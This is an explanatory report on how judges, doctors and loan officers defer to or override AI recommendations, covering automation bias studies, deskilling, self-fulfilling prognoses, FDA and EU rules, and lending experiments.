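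Law clerks draft many judges' opinions. If a judge may sign a clerk's draft after checking it carefully, the same care would seem to be enough for a draft by AI. One difference is that a clerk works for one judge, often for only a year or two, while a single model could draft opinions for thousands of judges. A column on the Canadian legal website Slaw warns that this could narrow the development of the common law, which depends on judges bringing different views to it.

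Lawsuits are unlikely to discourage judges in the United States from relying on AI for rulings. T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, the Nevada judge in his family law case, alleging that she had relied entirely on AI for a ruling. Judges are normally immune from being sued over their rulings, but Phillips argued that a decision without any human thought isn't a judicial act. A federal court dismissed his case on August 12, 2026, answering that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" (Berman, 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*).

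Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI at all. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* notes that the court also didn't decide whether a judge may use AI in this way. Doctors can be sued whether they accept or reject an AI's advice, but the decision means that a judge who does either risks a reversal on appeal or bad publicity, not damages.

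India's Supreme Court has proposed much stricter rules. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the draft, which would let courts use AI for tasks such as scheduling but not to reach judgments, set sentences or assess whether witnesses are credible. According to Sahdev's *Supreme Court AI rules* (2026), the draft would also ban "black-box" risk scores and the use of AI to decide who is eligible for bail. The court published the draft for comment in June, and the rules were still a draft in late November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran described them.

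A central provision of the draft is that no outcome may be reached "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone". A judge who reads an AI's draft judgment, finds it persuasive and signs it could argue that she has complied, because the algorithm didn't act alone. The broader ban on using AI to reach judgments might still apply to her, but only if somebody could show that the AI's draft had determined her decision.

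Fabricated citations are easier to police than a draft's influence on a judge, because anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists. A court would need a record of what the judge thought before she read the draft to find out whether she would have ruled differently without it. *When AI enters courtroom, justice must remain human* (Singh, 2026) reports that in July India's Supreme Court set aside orders by two company law tribunals that had relied on fake AI-generated citations. A bill in New York would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their rulings, according to Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026).

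## Evidence from medicine

Researchers can run experiments on doctors that would be hard to run on judges. A radiologist can read the same scan with and without an AI's advice, and a biopsy often shows which reading was right. But choice models are harder to tell from outcome models in medicine, because both are trained on records full of doctors' decisions.

### Doctors' decisions in the data

A diagnosis in a hospital record is a doctor's conclusion. Developers who train a model on such diagnoses get a model of what doctors conclude, even if they describe it as a model of disease. For example, the labels in CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, come from radiologists' written reports. If radiologists tend to miss a certain kind of fracture, a model trained on their reports will probably miss it too, and testing the model on more of their reports won't reveal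 the problem. Biopsy results are better labels, but doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease, so most other patients have no biopsy label.

Doctors' opinions also enter the data through the tests they order. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A model can learn that patients with a troponin order are more likely to be having a heart attack, even if it never sees the result. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, cite the finding that, on average, patients with abnormal white blood cell counts are more likely to survive three years than patients whose counts were normal but whose blood was taken at an unusual time. A blood test in the middle of the night often means that a doctor was worried.

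Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could predict patients' outcomes from a record of what hospital staff did, using data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals. The model's inputs were each patient's demographic details, some facts about the admission, and the tests, drugs and procedures that the hospital charged for on the first day. They did not include test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The researchers compared the model with published models that had used the full electronic record. The figures below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

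| Outcome | Model using charges | Model using full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The model using charges therefore achieved between 78% and 89% of the full-record models' improvement over chance. These percentages don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from doctors' judgement, because many charges are routine, and demographic and admission details alone provided much of the accuracy. The comparison is also rough because the full-record models came from only two hospitals. Still, a risk model that does no better than the one using charges may give doctors little information beyond what their own orders already reveal.

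Such a model can also mislead. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model's risk score stays high because she ordered the test. If she responds to the score by ordering more tests, those orders could raise it further.

### Following wrong advice

A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

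The first two columns of figures below are the experiment's results, and the last two are rough estimates derived from them.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Estimated deference rate | Estimated accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

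As with the bail judges, the deference rate is the difference between the two results. The radiologist's accuracy without the AI is the share she got right when the AI was wrong, divided by the share of cases in which she didn't defer. Both calculations assume that the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult.

By these estimates, deferring to the AI was reasonable for the inexperienced radiologists. The AI was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms, and with its help they were right on about 62%, compared with an estimated 49% alone. They would have done better still by copying every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists gained nothing, since they were right about 71% of the time with the AI and an estimated 72% without it. Telling all radiologists to be more sceptical of this AI might therefore make the inexperienced ones less accurate.

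*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

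AI training doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters less than usual because the researchers chose the errors. A better model would make fewer mistakes, which might give doctors less practice at catching them.

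Some newer studies examine why doctors change their minds, which the deference rate doesn't measure. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, published in June 2026, trainee radiologists gave reasons for revising their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

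Another 2026 study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, counts a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This could overstate the bias, since some trainees would have made the same mistake alone.

### Underusing good advice

Doctors can also give an AI too little weight. In an experiment published in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI's estimates of how likely chest X-rays were to show various conditions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. One reason was "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own.

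Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and a radiologist raises her estimate for one patient to 50% after seeing a shadow on an X-ray. The AI also reports 50%. If it based its estimate on separate evidence, she should now be 90% sure, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by nine, taking them from 1:9 to 9:1. But if the AI relied only on the same shadow, she should stay at 50%.

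This mistake would be especially easy to make with a choice model. A model trained on a radiologist's past readings will usually agree with her for the same reasons she had, so its agreement should add little to her confidence.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) also found that doctors gained little from a capable AI. In the trial, fifty doctors worked on difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, not a significant difference, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group.

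These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested rating, which they could copy, whereas Agarwal's saw a probability and had to decide how to use it. A doctor can also give an AI's advice too little weight on average and still follow it in the cases where it is wrong.

### Deference in routine use

Experiments usually last a few hours, so they can't show what happens as doctors get used to an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The study covers over 100,000 scans. Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. They rejected 30% of its flags at first and 12% by the second year.

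Rising agreement between radiologists and an AI tool could mean that radiologists learned to trust a good tool, that they stopped checking its output, or that the tool improved. Suppose radiologists alone would have agreed with 70% of the AI's flags throughout. Agreement of 88% would then imply that they deferred to the AI on 0.18/0.30 = 60% of the flags they would otherwise have rejected. If the AI improved so much that they would now agree with 88% on their own, that rate could be zero. Hospitals would need to hide some of the AI's outputs at random to distinguish these explanations.

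Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Each radiologist's monthly volume of scans nearly doubled, and patients' mortality didn't change. That is reassuring, though mortality is a blunt measure of whether radiologists are missing clots.

### Do doctors lose their skills?

A hospital needs doctors who can still work well without the AI, both to catch its mistakes and to provide fresh training data. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) found signs that this ability can decline within months. The study followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible polyps during colonoscopies. The AI was on some days and off others, and the researchers examined the colonoscopies done without it.

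In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The AI may not have caused all of this. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been less careful, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors could also see when the AI was off, so they may have become less attentive without losing any skill. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per patient didn't change, though they were rare. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss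 of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

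| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 matched patients at a single centre over three years, half of them examined with AI. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. Rapid deskilling is possible but far from established.

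If the Polish result is right, it also affects how researchers should measure an AI's benefits. During the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they didn't, so the AI seemed to help. But both rates were below the 28.4% from before they started using AI. Randomly withholding an AI's output shows how doctors perform without it now, which may differ from how they would perform if they had never used it.

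A decline would also damage the training data. When a doctor overlooks a polyp that the AI also missed, the record shows a healthy patient, and the next model trains on that record.

### The FDA's guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document issued on January 29, explains which software qualifies for the exemption. Software that analyses medical images doesn't, so the mammogram, aneurysm and colonoscopy systems would all count as devices. To qualify, software must also support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations.

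The guidance warns that automation bias can cause errors of commission and omission, and that urgency makes the bias worse because people have no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore doesn't qualify. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA had already revised the guidance on January 6, replacing the 2022 version. Under the 2022 version, automation bias helped to determine whether software was replacing a doctor's judgement, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. The current version addresses automation bias under the requirement that the doctor can review the basis for the software's advice.

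Software that offers a list of options, even a ranked one, can qualify for the exemption. Software that gives one specific recommendation formally can't, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider and software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not software that predicts that risk over the next 24 hours. However, somebody has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and the doctor may want help with exactly that decision.

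People may not check a recommendation even when they can. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the mammograms in front of them and still followed many wrong suggestions.

The FDA recommends that developers describe their methods, data and validation studies in plain language, and that the software flag missing patient information. It does not specifically recommend that developers say whether the model predicts patients' outcomes or doctors' decisions. A doctor who sees a recommended antibiotic would want to know whether similar patients recovered after taking it, or whether other doctors merely tend to prescribe it.

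### Prognoses that make themselves true

Even a model that predicts outcomes rather than decisions can help cause the outcomes that seem to confirm it. If it predicts that a patient will die soon, doctors may withhold treatment as futile, and when the patient dies, the prediction is counted as correct. Doctors have long worried about this with patients who are in a coma after a cardiac arrest. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how it can happen at a hypothetical cancer centre.

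A cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. A model correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so doctors stop treating patients with fast-growing tumours, even though those are the tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

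Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these numbers surviving six months:

| Tumour | Survivors when all get radiotherapy | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |

Before the change, predicting that the slow-growing group would survive and the fast-growing group would die was right for 60 + 60 = 120 of the 200 patients, or 60%. After the change, the same predictions are right for 60 + 80 = 140, or 70%, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model's measured performance improves because twenty more patients die within six months.

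Checking the model's calibration, meaning whether its probabilities match how often the event occurs, would reveal the change. The model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if it has no effect on outcomes. However, the hospital might conclude from the mismatch that the model was too optimistic and lower the 40% to 20%, which would make withholding radiotherapy seem even more reasonable.

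A model can also look less accurate because it helps patients. If doctors give effective drugs to the patients whom a model rates most likely to have a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the AUC may fall. A hospital that judged the model only by its accuracy might then stop using it even though it was saving lives.

The proofs cover a simple case in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the example requires only a treatment that works and doctors who withhold it from patients with a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

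Predicting survival both with and without radiotherapy would also help. In this example, predicted survival would be 60% either way for patients with slow-growing tumours, and 40% with radiotherapy or 20% without it for patients with fast-growing ones. A doctor who saw all four predictions would know to treat the patients with fast-growing tumours.

### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

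A patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia can't choose a treatment. Relatives or doctors often have to choose what they think the patient would have wanted, a standard called substituted judgement. Under this standard, a forecast of a choice can be a good reason for a decision. A daughter can justify refusing a ventilator for her father by explaining that he would have refused it, although the loan officer can't justify refusing the plumber by explaining that she usually refuses such people. The daughter's explanation works because the choice was her father's to make.

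Relatives aren't very good at these forecasts. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies that asked patients what they would want in hypothetical situations, then asked their relatives or other chosen representatives to guess their answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. The guesses were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or had discussed the subject with them.

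Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a patient preference predictor, a model that would use survey data to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. It could also relieve families of some of the burden of guessing. In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues found that even a very simple forecast, predicting the most common choice for every patient, was about as accurate as asking the representatives whom elderly patients had chosen. In a later survey of more than 1,000 hospital patients by Wendler and colleagues, most supported using a predictor.

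In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and other personal data. It might pick up values that a survey would miss. But the digital twins that Wang and colleagues tested were almost useless at telling individuals apart, so anyone using a personalised predictor would need strong evidence that it does better on questions of life and death.

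Some philosophers object that predicting a patient's choice from other people's preferences doesn't respect him as an individual. He might want a ventilator because he disagrees with most people of his age and background. Defenders of these predictions reply that relatives also rely on generalisations, and that many patients may care more about getting the treatment they want than about how somebody worked that out.

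Overall accuracy also doesn't show which patients are affected by the mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator and 30 would want one. If relatives are right 68% of the time in both groups, about 22 patients get a ventilator they didn't want and about 10 go without one they did want. A predictor that always forecasts refusal is right 70% of the time, but all 30 patients who wanted a ventilator go without. The predictor is more accurate than the relatives, but it is the worse method if wrongly letting someone die is much worse than wrongly keeping them alive for a while.

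Nobody can check the forecast against the patient's own unassisted decision, because he can't make one. Developers can test a predictor on healthy people, but their preferences may change when they become ill. Some patients recover and can say whether they are glad to have had the treatment, but nobody can ask a patient who died after doctors withheld it because of the forecast.

Patients may also care who decides. In 2000, Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported on seriously ill and elderly hospital patients who had been asked about resuscitation. More than 70% said that if they could no longer decide, they would rather have their family and doctor decide than have their own stated preferences followed. Even if a model correctly predicts that such a patient would refuse a ventilator, he may have wanted his daughter to decide.

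## Evidence from lending

Some lenders built models to copy their best staff, while others built models to predict default directly. Predicting default mostly prevailed. Loans also suit experiments, because a lender eventually learns whether each borrower repaid.

### From copying experts to predicting default

In the 1980s American Express employed authorizers to decide whether to allow unusual card purchases. The company then built the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system, which is a program of if-then rules drawn from experienced staff's knowledge. According to BizRules, a trade website that interviewed the director in charge, the system handled the small share of requests that needed human attention and simulated how experienced credit agents decide. According to a Computerworld article quoted by the blogger jjwiseman (2003), the first prototype had 520 rules, a later version had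 more than 1,000, and the system did the work of 700 employees.

The program settled some purchases itself and sent the rest to an authorizer with a recommendation. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) describes a sister program that advised staff on risky accounts. If there were too many cases, a manager could let that program resolve more of them without a person, so the same rules that had produced advice could then make the decisions.

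Statistical scoring already existed when companies were building these systems. Tamai and Fujita (1989), in *Development of an expert system for credit card application assessment*, noted that lenders widely used scoring, and they proposed a program that would follow human decision-making more closely. A US patent, *Expert credit recommendation method and system*, also contrasts its approach with numeric scoring, and both documents present resemblance to an expert as an advantage. But a lender mainly wants to be repaid, and once it has thousands of repayment records, it can predict repayment directly.

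FICO, which Fair Isaac introduced in 1989, became the best-known American credit score. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) reports that algorithms now decide many applications for credit cards and car loans with little human oversight, while people still make the final decision on mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, provide software that gives verdicts such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer". A lender can ignore the verdict, but may then find the loan harder to sell. A lender that follows an "Approve" is still liable if the loan turns out to break the rules.

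### Who each model rejects

A model of loan officers' approvals and a model of repayment can approve the same number of applicants but different ones. Suppose a bank sorts past applicants into four groups. The choice model approves a group if officers usually approved it. The outcome model approves a group if its default rate is below 11%, the break-even point in the plumber's case.

| Applicants | Officers lent to | Default rate | Choice model | Outcome model |
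|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long accounts, no missed payments | 95% | 2% | Lend | Lend |
| Long accounts, some missed payments | 70% | 15% | Lend | Refuse |
| Short accounts, no missed payments | 20% | 6% | Refuse | Lend |
| Short accounts, some missed payments | 5% | 25% | Refuse | Refuse |

If 100 new applicants arrive from each group, each model approves 200 of them, but only 100 applicants are approved by both. Of the 200 borrowers each model approves, 17 default under the choice model and 8 under the outcome model. If the bank gains £1,500 on each repaid loan and loses £12,000 on each default, it makes £70,500 with the choice model and £192,000 with the outcome model.

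The officers in this example put too much weight on long accounts, and the choice model has learned to do the same. It matches their decisions on 85% of applications, while the outcome model matches them on 60%. A bank that chose between the models by how often they agreed with its officers would pick the less profitable one.

The example assumes that the applicants whom officers refused would have repaid as often as similar people who got loans. A real bank can't check this from its own records.

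### Scores that worked before anyone saw them

Staff won't necessarily follow an outcome model when a lender introduces one. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. Its loan officers gather facts in person, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunch. A committee that includes the officer and the branch manager then decides on the loan. If the committee can't decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information, both of which cost the bank money.

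The bank had a new score that predicted default from the information officers already collected. For four months in eight branches, the researchers assigned each application at random to one of three groups:

- the committee decided without the score;
- the committee saw the score first;
- the committee made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

Without the score, committees failed to decide 11% of cases. The score cut that share by 4.6 percentage points, or about 42%. Committees that had the score also spent 16% longer on each application, so they weren't using it as a shortcut.

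The share of cases decided was 5.2 points higher in the third group than among committees without scores. Reading the score was not the main cause, since 3.9 points of that increase, or 75%, came before committees saw it. They almost never changed a provisional decision afterwards. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score mainly gave committees a reason to use what they already knew. Members may have worked harder because their judgement would soon be compared with the score, or felt safer deciding because they could later use the score to justify their decisions.

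By the third month, committees were deciding about as many cases without scores as with them. Paravisini and Schoar think members had learned to work out the score from the file. Committees might also have become used to making decisions. Either way, a bank that withheld scores at random after two months would have found little difference and might have concluded that scores had no effect.

The loans seem to have improved slightly. Compared with similar branches outside the trial, the share of loans that defaulted fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a base of 9.5%, though this result is only weakly significant. There was no sign that committees had started to ignore information the score left out.

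### When discretion adds information

People deciding alone often do worse than a model. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) studied 140,000 car loan applications that a lender had randomly assigned to a human or a machine for underwriting, the decision whether to lend and on what terms. The machine's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. According to the published version, people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complex, risky ones, where a lender might most want a person's opinion.

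This leaves open whether a person who has seen the machine's output can improve on it. Costello, Down and Mehta tested this in *Machine + Man* (2019) with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. Each subscribed to a service, Credit2B, whose model recommended how much credit to give each customer. The researchers randomly gave half of the companies a slider for adjusting the recommendation to reflect their "expertise and private information". The others could still depart from the model to varying degrees, so the experiment compared more discretion with less.

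Companies with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations without lending more in total. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the others. Nearly all of the benefit came from private firms with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private firms that were active online, the model alone did just as well. Discretion apparently helped where lenders had information that was unavailable to the model.

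The slider made payment worse among customers whom several lenders were competing for. Costello and colleagues found that orders grew much faster at the companies with the slider, so some of these companies may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. In that case, the lender was pursuing a different goal from the one the model was designed for, and a late payment doesn't show that the lender misjudged the customer. The results for particular types of customer are less certain than the overall result, because the researchers hadn't registered those comparisons in advance. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

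UCLA Anderson Review describes another case where local knowledge seems to help. Researchers estimated that up to 15% of borrowers trying to refinance subprime mortgages looked too risky on paper but deserved approval. Local underwriters avoided about half of these mistaken rejections and made fewer loans that were likely to default.

People can also be useful when conditions change. *When Models Fail* (2025) reports that automated underwriting of American car loans got substantially worse, judged by later defaults, when the Covid-19 pandemic made borrowers' data a less reliable guide.

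### When discretion adds error

Loan officers at a Chinese lender to small businesses made its lending decisions until 2020. An AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have decided after reading the AI's recommendation and interviewing the applicant online for about half an hour. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined the loans the lender approved in 2024 and found that the AI had recommended refusing 61% of them.

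The figure leaves out applications that both the AI and the officer rejected, so it is not the override rate. It does show that these officers did not automatically accept the AI's refusals.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' changes raised the average profit on a loan from 12,109 to 13,153 yuan, although they lowered profit on about 43% of loans. The average gain is doubtful because the researchers assumed that, for each loan the AI would have refused, the company would have lent to somebody else who would have repaid or defaulted just as the actual borrower did. Under this assumption, refusing a borrower who went on to default adds little to the AI's estimated profit.

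The comparisons between types of loan are more informative. Officers added more value when their notes contained facts the AI lacked, such as a son's willingness to help repay or an explanation of a lawsuit. For loans with notes about family support, their contribution was higher by about 0.5% of the amount lent. It was lower by about 1% when the officer and borrower came from the same home town, and by 0.7% when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues. The company displayed that tally on a large screen in the meeting room.

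The biggest drop, about 1.5%, was for borrowers who also had loans elsewhere. Chen and colleagues see this as algorithm aversion, because the AI is good at such complicated cases and officers should have left more of them to it. Officers might instead have believed, wrongly, that they had learned something important about those debts from the interview.

So the same freedom lets an officer act on a fact about the borrower's family or do a favour for someone from home. A lender can try to encourage the first kind of override by helping officers recognise when the model is wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that this made evaluators' disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent.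 They did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict each other. Their corrections reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad loans, whereas evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

Evaluators may also need more information. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a separate field experiment at an Asian microloan company, in which evaluators improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information about the applicant and the machine's explanation.

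### Why a coarser signal can work better

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested a way of getting people to defer more to a good model. They recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience and paid them 10 cents for each correct decision on real past applications. An AI had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on a scale from 0 to 100. Every specialist judged ten applications under each of five conditions: no AI, the full score, and three in which they were told only whether the score was above or below a cutoff of 30, 50 or 70.

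Specialists were right 68% of the time without the AI, 70% with the full score and 74% when they learned only whether the score was above 50. They did no better with the other two cut-offs than with the full score. They would have been right in 82% of cases if they had always followed the AI, and in 66% if they had approved everyone.

Giving a specialist less information about the AI's forecast can improve her decision. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying, so approval is the better choice. The specialist's own estimate is 35%, and she wrongly gives the two figures equal weight, so she arrives at 45% and refuses. If she learns only that the AI's figure is above 50%, and knows that such figures average 80%, she arrives at 57.5% and approves. The message groups a borderline applicant with strong ones, which makes up for her giving the AI too little weight.

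The method can also backfire. If the score is 95 and her own estimate is 10%, the full score would bring her to 52.5%, but the message would bring her only to 45%, so she would wrongly refuse. The method works if the first situation is more common, which depends on the cut-off.

The results give a rough estimate of the deference rate, d. If specialists defer equally often whether or not they are right, their accuracy should rise from 68% towards 82% in proportion to d. The message raised it by 6 of those 14 points, so d was about 43%. The full score raised it by 2 points, so d was about 14%, though that gain was not statistically significant.

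More deference helped here because the AI had all the specialists' information and they added nothing useful. The same message might do harm at the Chinese lender, where officers sometimes learn important facts in an interview. A coarse message from a choice model would be riskier still, since "Officers would probably refuse" could push the specialist towards a common mistake.

Many specialists didn't want the simpler signal, either. Offered a choice at the end, 69 chose the full score, 45 a message and 35 no AI.

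### When the law treats the score as the decision

If a lender nearly always follows a score, the company that produced the score has arguably made the decision. The EU's highest court accepted a version of this argument in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When OQ asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA explained its scoring method in general terms but kept the details secret, and said that the decision was the lender's.

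Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company may make these decisions only in certain cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The Court reasoned that otherwise people would be unable to get an explanation from either company. The lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to because it hadn't made the decision.

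The Court said more about explanations in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Giving them a complicated formula isn't enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

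With an outcome model, the plumber could learn from such an explanation that a third year of accounts would have cut his estimated risk of default from 14% to 9%. A choice model could be used to show him how the extra year would have changed his estimated chance of refusal. That would accurately explain the model's output, but he still wouldn't know whether having only two years of accounts has anything to do with repayment.

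Regulators have begun to enforce these duties. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had not properly explained automated rejections of credit card applications. A revised EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person made the final decision. By contrast, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 clarifying that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires companies judging whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement" to consider how far it relied on profiling.

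American lenders face a similar dispute under different laws. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a lawsuit accusing Wells Fargo of discriminating through its credit-scoring algorithm. The bank argues that it uses the score only to sort applications, so that riskier ones go to more experienced staff.

The phrase "draws strongly" describes something close to a high deference rate, but the Court set no number and didn't say how to measure it. The German court that referred the SCHUFA case had reported that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That is how often lenders' decisions agreed with poor scores, and d also depends on how many of these applicants lenders would have refused anyway. For a bank that refuses 95% of applicants with poor scores, d is 50% if it would have refused 90% of them without the scores, and 92% if it would have refused only 40%.

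The figure should also come only from applicants with poor scores. A bank might treat a poor score as final but keep reading the file when the score is good. Its average deference rate could then be modest even though the people most likely to complain had received an effectively automated decision. The right also belongs to each individual, and d, as an average over many cases, can't establish whether an officer read that person's file carefully.

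A bank that wanted to stay outside Article 22 could lower d by telling its officers to override the score more often. That might satisfy a court without helping borrowers, since the evidence from China suggests that many overrides make loans worse.

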